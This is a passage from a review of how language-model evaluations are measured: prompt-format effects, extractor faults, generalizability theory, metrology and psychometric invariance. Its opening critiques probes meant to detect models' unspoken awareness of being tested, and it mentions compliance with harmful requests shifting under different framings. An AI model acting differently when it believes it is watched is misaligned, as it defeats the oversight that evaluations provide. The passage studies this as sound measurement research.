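*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) weakens that conclusion using the same 400 prompts. One group of prompts consists of artificial multiple-choice questions about the model's situation, and the other of real user requests. Noël trained a classifier only on which words the prompts contained, and it separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.993, compared with about 0.515 when Noël shuffled the labels. A rewrite that preserves the meaning may preserve the difference between the groups, so a probe could still separate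 them after the rewrites without detecting anything about evaluation.

Noël also tested whether published probe scores were higher than a meaningless probe would get. These scores measure how far the AUC is from 0.5 at the layer with the largest gap, so even a meaningless probe gets a positive score. Probes built from shuffled labels reached 70% to 116% of the published values for four Qwen2.5 models. For the largest of the four, the published score was 0.190, and the shuffled versions averaged 0.203 or 0.220, depending on the prompt layout.

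In a crossed design, Noël then combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, keeping the task text identical. Across the same four models, the correlation between model size and probe score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 and was positive for 21 of the 36 combinations. Four models are very few for a correlation, but each combination gave a similar trend on separate halves of the test prompts, so noise in the prompts is not the main reason the correlations differ. A researcher who tried only one combination could have reported that awareness grows with model size or that it shrinks, depending on the combination chosen.

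To control for length and format, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trains six of its ten probes on sentences in which a model mentions being tested and on other sentences that match them in both respects.

Nayan and colleagues also ran a null control, sending models identical harmless prompts under two labels. Compliance rates differed by at most 0.83 percentage points, or one reply in 120. By comparison, some changes to the framing of harmful requests moved compliance by 30 points or more. Models nearly always comply with harmless requests, so the noise on harmful ones may be larger, but it is unlikely to explain effects of that size.

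### Scores over many prompts

If the choice of prompt affects a score, an evaluator can treat prompts like questions, sampling several and reporting the spread of scores. The difficulty is the extra compute required, as in the search over formats by Sclar and colleagues.

Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, reduced this with a method called PromptEval. It tests only a small share of the combinations, spread evenly over templates and questions, and predicts the rest from a formula used in educational testing. In its simplest form, the probability that template i gives a right answer to question j is

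P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

where θᵢ measures how well the model does with the template and βⱼ how hard the question is. Templates take the place of students in an exam where each student answers only a few of the questions. On MMLU, PromptEval estimated the distribution of scores over 100 templates accurately with as many replies as two ordinary runs, or 2% of the full number.

The result is a distribution instead of a single score. The median describes typical performance, the 95th percentile describes what a skilled prompt writer might get, and the 5th percentile describes what a user might get from a poor prompt. The simple formula assumes that a template helps or hurts equally on every question. This assumption fails if, for example, one template hurts only when the options are long.

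*CreditAudit* (2026) reports the average and standard deviation of each model's scores across several system prompts, then grades each model by comparing its standard deviation with other models'. The standard deviation is more useful than the grade, because the grade can change when someone adds another model to the comparison.

Prompts distort comparisons between models mainly when they affect the models differently. Suppose each prompt shifts each model's score by an independent amount with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With one prompt, the gap between two models then has a standard deviation of √2 × 3, or 4.2 points. Averaging over nine prompts reduces this to 1.4 points. Adding questions does not reduce this part of the error.

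Noël's probe scores are an extreme case. Their reliability coefficient was 0.018 with one prompt, where 1 would mean that the scores reflect only stable differences between models. Unlimited test items would have raised it to only 0.021, while unlimited prompts would have raised it to 0.541. These figures come from four small models in one family. The values were different in two other families, but prompts mattered more than items in all three.

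More prompts do not repair a faulty extractor, so evaluators should check the scorer before they pay for them.

### A checking procedure, cheapest test first

Suppose a company tests two versions of its model on 1,000 four-option questions about drug interactions, at temperature zero. The old version scores 74% and the new one 52%. The company wants to know whether the new version has lost medical knowledge.

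1. **Read some replies.** The extractor found no answer in 240 of the new version's replies and almost none of the old version's. A person reads 50 of the 240. Most give the option letter in bold type, and the rest stop in the middle of a sentence.

2. **Test the scorer with hand-written replies.** It accepts "B" but rejects the same letter in bold, so the scorer has a fault that has nothing to do with medicine.

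3. **Re-score the stored replies.** A repaired extractor can read 170 of the 240 replies, and 130 of those are right. The new version's score rises to 65%, and the old version's stays at 74%. With a shuffled answer key, both versions score about 25%, as they should if neither prefers certain letters, so the repaired scorer is not giving credit for everything.

4. **Regenerate the replies that were cut off.** The remaining 70 replies all reached the token limit. With a higher limit, 50 of them are right, which brings the new version to 70%. The other replies ended before the limit, so they do not need to be repeated. The gap is now four points. If the two versions differ in correctness on 20% of the questions, the standard error of the gap is about 1.4 points, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it.

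5. **Remove the questions.** This takes one short run per version. Both score 31% from the options alone. The test gives away some answers, which the company should report, but there is no sign that this favors the old version.

6. **Cross the two versions with several templates.** This is the most expensive step, so it comes last. Over nine templates, including the original, the old version leads by an average of 0.5 points, and the gap has a standard deviation of 3 points. The 95% interval for the average gap is roughly −1.8 to 2.8 points.

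Of the original 22-point drop, 13 points came from the extractor and 5 from the token limit. The remaining 4 appeared with the original template but mostly disappeared across the nine templates. The company has no good evidence that the new version answers questions about drug interactions less accurately, although the data are still compatible with a two-point loss. If the four-point gap had persisted across the templates, the next step would have been for a pharmacist to read the questions that only the old version got right.

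## What carries over from psychometrics, survey research and metrology

Several checks in that procedure come from fields older than language models. Psychometrics deals with psychological and educational tests, survey research with how people answer questions, and metrology with measurement in general. Evaluators have borrowed mathematical methods, instruments such as questionnaires, and findings about how people respond from these fields. A method carries over if its assumptions about sampling and error hold for models. An instrument carries over if its items relate to the property being measured in the same way in models as in people. A finding carries over if the mechanism that produces the effect in people, or one that works the same way, also operates in models.

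### Splitting up the variance of a score

*Generalizability theory* is a method for estimating how well a score from one set of conditions would hold under others that the researcher considers equally acceptable. It is common in education, where the mark on an essay depends on the student, the task, the rater and the occasion. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) uses a typical design in which 30 people write on several tasks and two human raters or seven AI raters mark their writing. The writer is the *object of measurement*, and the tasks and raters are *facets*. Researchers estimate how much of the variance in marks comes from each source, then calculate how dependable the marks would be with more tasks or more raters.

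In a benchmark, the model takes the writer's place, and questions and prompt formats can be the facets. If every model answers every question in every format, the score of one model on one question in one format is

X = μ + m + i + f + mi + mf + if + e

Here μ is the overall average, and m, i and f are the effects of the model, the question (or item) and the format. Pairs of letters are interactions, so mf is positive when a format suits this model better than it suits the others. The last term, e, includes variation between runs. The table gives invented variances for models that average about 75%, with right answers scored 1 and wrong answers scored 0.

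| Source | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.0025 | Real differences, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points |
| Question | 0.08 | Some questions are harder for every model |
| Format | 0.0004 | Some formats lower every model's score |
| Model × question | 0.06 | Models find different questions hard |
| Model × format | 0.0009 | Formats favor particular models, with a standard deviation of 3 points |
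| Question × format | 0.005 | Some formats make particular questions harder |
| Remainder | 0.04 | Everything else, including chance |

Only effects that differ between models can change a ranking. With n_i questions and n_f formats, the *relative error variance* is therefore

σ²(relative) = σ²(mi)/n_i + σ²(mf)/n_f + σ²(e)/(n_i n_f)

The *generalizability coefficient* is σ²(m) divided by the sum of σ²(m) and this error. It runs from 0 to 1, and researchers often want at least 0.8.

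| Questions × formats | Replies per model | Error, percentage points | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 100 | 4.4 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.71 |
| 100 × 10 | 1,000 | 2.7 | 0.77 |
| 250 × 4 | 1,000 | 2.2 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 × 10 | 10,000 | 1.2 | 0.94 |

Asking 250 questions in four formats takes as many responses per model as asking 1,000 questions in one format, and gives a more dependable ranking. With a single format, even an unlimited number of questions would raise the coefficient only to 0.74, because adding questions does not reduce the model × format variance.

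Estimating a model's accuracy, and not just its rank, also requires counting the variance from questions, formats and their interaction. The resulting *absolute error* is 3.0 points for the 250 × 4 design. The two kinds of error can differ greatly. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models choices between two legitimate courses of action. The order of the models stayed similar across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, even when scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale.

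The coefficient also depends on which models are evaluated. If the models in the example differed by a standard deviation of only one point, the 250 × 4 design's coefficient would drop from 0.83 to 0.17, although the error would still be 2.2 points. Reporting the error in points is safer.

### Do the assumptions hold for models?

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied this algebra to model judges, with 42 combinations of model and prompt, nine judges and three runs. The judges rated replies from 0 to 5. On questions from MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, the coefficient for a single judge could not exceed 0.60 however many questions the models answered. The limit was 0.80 when Anand counted only the six current judges, so it depends on which judges an evaluator would accept. Asking judges to choose between two replies, in both orders, raised the limit to 0.99. But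 a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first, so evaluators using this method have to balance the order.

The theory assumes that conditions are *exchangeable*, meaning that any of them could replace any other. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, therefore allows only prompt variants with the same task, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. On MMLU, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the average score, and the prompt terms together accounted for 2.7%. Messing's rule excludes many of the changes that caused the large format effects in earlier sections, so the findings are compatible. A prompt that asks for JSON and one that asks for a letter may not be exchangeable, in which case an evaluator should report their results separately.

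On a safety benchmark, by contrast, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. These figures come from one combination of test, prompts and judges, so evaluators should estimate their own in a small pilot.

Repeated runs must also be separate observations. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the judges was storing replies, so 99.8% of the repeats initially came back identical to the first run, which would have made the judges seem almost perfectly consistent. Even genuine repeats may add little. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Žatuchin in which going from one run to 20 raised the coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

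### Uncertainty budgets

Metrologists assume that no measurement is exact. *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) describes their accepted framework, the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, which calls for an interval around every result. An *uncertainty budget* lists everything that could affect the result, estimates a standard deviation for each entry, and combines independent entries:

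u = √(u₁² + u₂² + …)

The variances in the worked example give an uncertainty budget for one model's accuracy on 1,000 questions in one format. The choice of questions contributes 1.2 percentage points, the format 3.6 and everything else 0.7. The combined uncertainty is 3.9 points, nearly all of it from the format.

*Repeatability* is how closely results agree when the same person repeats a measurement under the same conditions. *Reproducibility* is how closely they agree when something changes, such as the operator or the laboratory. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) describes a factory study in which several operators measure the same parts several times. The spread within one operator's measurements of one part gives the repeatability, and the differences between operators give the reproducibility. A benchmark study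 can treat prompt formats as the operators, so that differences in scores between formats give the reproducibility.

A score can be highly repeatable but hard to reproduce. A model that always takes the most probable answer should give nearly the same score every time, but the score can still change greatly with the template, as Hua and colleagues found for Gemma-2-9B. *Titanic overconfidence* (2026), about measurement in semiconductor manufacturing, explains that an influence nobody has listed can stay constant throughout a series of repeated measurements, so it adds nothing to their spread. A faulty answer extractor can likewise affect every run in the same way, so repeating the evaluation does not reveal it.

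Metrology's arithmetic applies to accuracy, which is a quantity, but is harder to apply to a single answer such as "B" or "toxic", which is a category. According to *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025), metrology's main guides barely cover categorical results, though some specialized standards do.

### Ability, difficulty and current guidance

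*Item response theory* estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Maia Polo and colleagues used its simplest formula, with prompt templates in place of students. A common extension adds a discrimination parameter a:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))

Here θ is ability and β difficulty. A question with a high a separates test-takers just below its difficulty from those just above it.

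The theory assumes that each question has the same difficulty for everyone at a given level of ability. Training can break this assumption. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. Extra training on law would make the law questions easier for one model and raise its estimated general ability, even though its chemistry had not improved.

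Difficulty for people is also a poor guide to difficulty for models. NIST tested 22 frontier models on three benchmarks for its February 2026 report, AI 800-3, which is summarized in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. On GPQA Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Evaluators therefore have to estimate difficulty from models' answers.

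AI 800-3 uses *generalized linear mixed models*, which are closely related to item response theory. These statistical models estimate each AI model's capability and each question's difficulty, and they separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, a set of AI models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments are valid. They answered each table problem more consistently, but some table problems were much harder than others. Repeating questions is more useful for the argument task, because inconsistent answers cause more of the error there.

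Neither component can reveal the effect of a prompt format that stays the same throughout the test. An evaluator would have to vary the format and add it to the statistical model.

NIST published AI 800-2, its voluntary practical guidance, as a draft for comment in January 2026. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. NAAIMES built on the draft in July and adopted the psychometric vocabulary of constructs and validity. It recommends scoring every model the same way but allows different prompts when the aim is to find out the most each model can do. It also warns that automated grading can push evaluators toward measuring properties that are easy to score automatically.

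In August, NIST (2026) added TEVV-Athlon, a framework for assessing the real-world impact of AI systems. So the guidance now draws on both statistics and test theory, though methods for checking whether a test measures the same thing in people and models are still found mostly in research papers.

### Scores that share a method

Psychologists use the term *common method variance* for variation that comes from how they collected the scores. Suppose two unrelated traits each have variance σ_t², and a shared response habit adds variance σ_c² to both scores. The correlation between the scores is then

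σ_c² / (σ_t² + σ_c²)

If the habit varies as much as the traits do, two unrelated traits will correlate at 0.5.

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, looked for such a pattern in 50 models' answers to 45 questionnaires. The questionnaires covered subjects as different as empathy, values and cognitive style, but a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the scores. Answers from models at one end were more likely to attribute feelings, bodily sensations and other inner experiences to the model, and less likely to be socially desirable.

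The 47.1% may overstate how much ordinary trait scores have in common. The researchers summarized each questionnaire by the main way the models' answers differed, not by its standard scoring rules. If the same habit was the largest difference on many questionnaires, this procedure would pick it out each time. The dimension also depends on what the items are about, so it is more than a preference for high or low numbers. It may partly reflect how developers train models to describe themselves.

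The standard remedy for format effects is to measure the same trait in several ways, and the arithmetic is the same whether people or models answer. Contreras's questionnaire for models used both direct statements and scenarios with four possible responses for each behavior. The two kinds of item should have ranked the 25 models similarly if they measured the same trait, but the average correlation between the rankings was −0.07.

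Two measurements can also share a method when one of them comes from a model judge. On responsiveness (how well a model adapts to the user), the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by model judges but only 0.18 with human ratings of the same replies. An evaluator who checked the questionnaire only against model judges would have thought it fairly accurate. The difference between the correlations was only just statistically significant, and this was one of several comparisons.

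### Measurement invariance

To compare people and models on a human questionnaire, researchers need *measurement invariance*. Let X be the answers to the items, ξ the trait, and g the group that a respondent belongs to. If F is the distribution of answers, the condition is

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every level y of the trait and every group. In words, once we know a respondent's level of the trait, knowing the group should not help us predict the answers.

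Researchers usually test the condition with a linear equation for each item:

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

The *loading* λ_i measures how strongly the trait affects the answer, α_i is a baseline, and ε_i is noise. Invariance has four levels, each adding a requirement to the one before. *Configural* invariance requires that the same items belong to the same traits in both groups. *Metric* invariance adds equal loadings, *scalar* invariance adds equal baselines, and *strict* invariance adds equal noise variance.

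Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, argues that directly comparing human and model averages requires at least scalar invariance, or an equivalent condition for scales with only a few points. A response bias, for example, raises or lowers the baselines, and this shift can look like a difference in the trait.

The simplest test uses opposite items. Lin cites work in which models agreed with both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert". Lin also cites a study by Peereboom and colleagues in which items grouped statistically mostly by the direction of scoring, not by the traits they were meant to measure. Meyer and colleagues found a bias share of 81% to 90%, which is consistent with these results.

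A second test compares loadings. In the 2026 paper by Sühr and colleagues, the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading on openness of 0.60 among 470 people and 0.25 among 100 runs of GPT-4. Squaring the loadings shows that openness explained 36% of the variation in people's answers but only 6% in GPT-4's.

This comparison shows only that repeated runs of one model do not behave like a sample of people. It can't show whether the items would measure differences between models. If GPT-4 had a fixed level of openness, its runs would differ only by chance, and no questionnaire could find a trait behind the differences. The researchers also had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because they had no variation, and they used a fallback rule that recorded refusals as "neutral".

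The third test is whether the items fit the proposed traits. High internal consistency does not guarantee that they do. Suppose a scale has 20 items in two unrelated groups of ten, and items in the same group correlate at 0.6. Cronbach's alpha is 0.89, although the scale measures two separate things.

Contreras's questionnaire has this combination of high consistency and poor fit. Its comparative fit index was 0.65, where 1 means the proposed structure fits perfectly and researchers usually want at least 0.90. Any estimate of fit is unreliable with only 25 models and hundreds of items, so Contreras relied more on finding the same groups again in a separate half of the data.

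### The dispute over human tests

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using human tests to measure human-like traits in AI and instead develop tests specific to AI. They compare current practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead. Psychological tests have the same problem when given to AI, because their developers chose and calibrated the items for a particular human population.

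They also argue that human-looking averages are weak evidence. In one sample, people's average Big Five scores ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. A model that gives the same answer to every item of a balanced questionnaire scores 3, which is within that range. Sühr and colleagues object to calling leaderboard results measurements of intelligence or personality, but not to leaderboards that only rank models on a task.

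Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, reply that full invariance often fails among human groups too. They cite a study of 12 East Asian and Northern European countries in which full invariance was hard to achieve, but partial adjustments still allowed comparisons. They see no reason to expect a model to resemble people more closely than human populations resemble one another.

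This is a fair objection to treating strict invariance as a pass mark, but it doesn't justify comparing raw averages when the test fails, because researchers who compare countries have the same problem and have to adjust for it. Agreeing with two opposite statements is also a more basic failure than a modest difference in loadings.

Bai and colleagues also argue that factor analysis, the method behind these tests, is the wrong tool for models that play assigned characters, because it may reject every current model without showing which ones are improving. They prefer to compare simulated populations with survey data, for instance on how personality traits change with age, and found that more detailed character descriptions brought the two closer. This comparison is a reasonable test for someone who needs realistic averages by age, but not enough for someone who wants to try out a new questionnaire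 on simulated respondents, because developing a questionnaire depends on how the answers to different items correlate.

### Models trained to imitate respondents

Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, tested those correlations directly. They kept two small language models fixed and trained add-on components that take five numbers, one for each Big Five trait, and adjust each model's answers to match. The training data came from 15,775 people who completed a 50-item questionnaire. They trained the components on 30 of the items and held back the other 20 for testing.

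They then generated artificial respondents and compared the loadings with those of people, using *Tucker's congruence coefficient*. For two sets of loadings a and b, it is

φ = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² · Σ bᵢ²)

The congruence coefficient was about 0.85 on the held-back items and 0.80 on a different questionnaire. Describing a character in the prompt gave a coefficient only about half as large on the held-back items. By convention, 0.85 is the threshold for fair similarity and 0.95 for equivalence, so 0.80 is a partial success. The coefficient is also lenient. Four loadings of 0.6 have a congruence of 0.89 with loadings of 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3, even though the second set gives some items three times the weight of others.

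Milano and Marocco acknowledge some circularity. The trait scores came from all 50 items, including the 20 held back, and they built the human correlations between traits into the artificial population. Their best evidence comes from questionnaires they did not use in training. For example, the artificial respondents reproduced the known main link between personality and grit. But published research on that link may have been in the original models' training data.

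The results show that a human questionnaire can keep much of its structure when researchers train a model to reproduce differences between people, but not that the model has a personality of its own.

Contreras's questionnaire, written for models, barely predicted their behavior either. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes profiles of qualities such as calibration and resistance to suggestion, but the proposal is conceptual. For now, the most direct way to measure a model's caution is still to rate its replies to requests that call for caution.

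### Which human effects to expect

A finding about people is a good guide to models only if there is a reason for the same effect to occur in models. People who read a list of answers tend to favor early options, while people who hear the list tend to favor late ones. The usual explanation is attention and memory. Neither effect transfers directly to a model that processes text as tokens. In models, the option letters can be the main cause of option bias. Didenko and colleagues report that when Zheng and colleagues removed the letters, GPT-3.5's option bias on MMLU fell from 5.5 to 1.0 on their measure.

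Some effects found in people may appear in models for different reasons. People give socially desirable answers partly to make a good impression, while a model may do so because developers trained it to be agreeable or because its training text contains many such answers. Survey researchers can promise people anonymity, but there is no reason to expect that promise to remove a habit a model learned in training. Fatigue and practice effects cannot build up across separate conversations if the model keeps no memory of them. Tjuatja and colleagues tested models for five survey biases and found none that matched people on all five, which also suggests that evaluators should test for each effect separately.

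Remedies that cancel out a bias are more likely to carry over to AI evaluation than the findings that inspired them. For example, showing the options in both orders balances a constant preference for the first one, whatever its cause.

The same caution applies to interpreting a good score. Psychologists use stories about mistaken beliefs to study how children understand other minds. Lin cites a study in which GPT-4's accuracy on one variant of such a story fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was *on* a box instead of *in* it. GPT-4 is old, and newer models may handle both versions, but research on what a pass means for a child still does not establish what it means for a model.

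### What counts as one respondent

Studies of people normally count each person as one respondent. In studies of AI models, researchers have counted runs, models and assigned characters as respondents. These designs can't replace each other, because comparing runs shows how random one model's answers are, comparing models shows how the models differ, and comparing characters shows how well a model can imitate differences between people.

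Counting repeated runs as separate respondents can make a small study look large. If N observations come in groups of n, and those within a group correlate at ρ, the effective sample size is

N / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

Contreras gave each item to 25 models 30 times, for 750 complete sets of answers. If runs of the same model correlated at 0.9, the 750 sets would carry only as much information as about 28 independent respondents. He therefore weighted the runs so that each model counted once.

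Models from one developer may not be independent either, because they often share training data and methods. If 20 models came from five families of four, and models in the same family correlated at 0.5, the effective sample size would be eight models. Anand found that judges from different families disagreed about 2.2 times as much as judges from the same family. When Contreras left out OpenAI's four models, the group of items about verbosity changed substantially, and its congruence with the original group was only 0.61.

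Models from one developer can differ widely. On the main dimension that Plisiecki and colleagues found, where scores ran from −10.3 to 8.1, GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.3. Counting a whole family as a single respondent would therefore be wrong. Leaving out one family at a time is a better way to check whether the conclusion holds.

Small samples of models also make ordinary significance tests unreliable. Didenko and colleagues warn that with 11 to 20 models, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time may give one 8% to 12% of the time. It is also unclear what population the models represent. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many built from a few originals, so even a random sample of that list would overrepresent some families.

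### Published questionnaires

Standard personality questionnaires are widely available, often with their scoring keys and research on their results. A model may have learned from this material which items belong together. Its consistent answers would then reflect knowledge of the questionnaire, like those of a person who had studied the key before taking the test. Song and colleagues found that consistency dropped after they rewrote items, which fits this explanation, although the new wording may also have changed what the items measured.

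Keeping questions private protects ability tests from this. PYMNTS describes a NIST program that lets outside researchers contribute hidden datasets. Keeping a personality questionnaire private helps less, because a new item about enjoying parties still resembles many published ones.

### No reference standard for capability

A laboratory can check its scale with an object of known mass. Evaluators can check single steps of the pipeline in a similar way, using an answer key for a question or a human reader for an extractor. But they have no model with a known amount of reasoning ability. An uncertainty budget can therefore show how much scores vary across formats, but not an error that affects all formats equally.

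Agreement with other benchmarks is only partial evidence that a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. Sühr and colleagues argue that a new test of "intelligence" may correlate with older ones because all of them reflect the amount of computation used in training. If the older tests do not measure intelligence, the correlation is no evidence that the new one does.

Evaluators can, however, create differences of known size or direction. Anand generated two extra sets of replies from each of 12 systems under identical settings. The true difference between such sets is zero, so any significant difference in their scores is a false alarm. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers can also change a model's training and check whether its scores change as expected. For instance, researchers could train two copies of a model and leave chemistry out of one copy's data. A valid chemistry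 test should then separate the copies, but a history test should not. This is a more direct check on validity than psychologists can usually perform on people, though it would not provide an absolute scale of ability.
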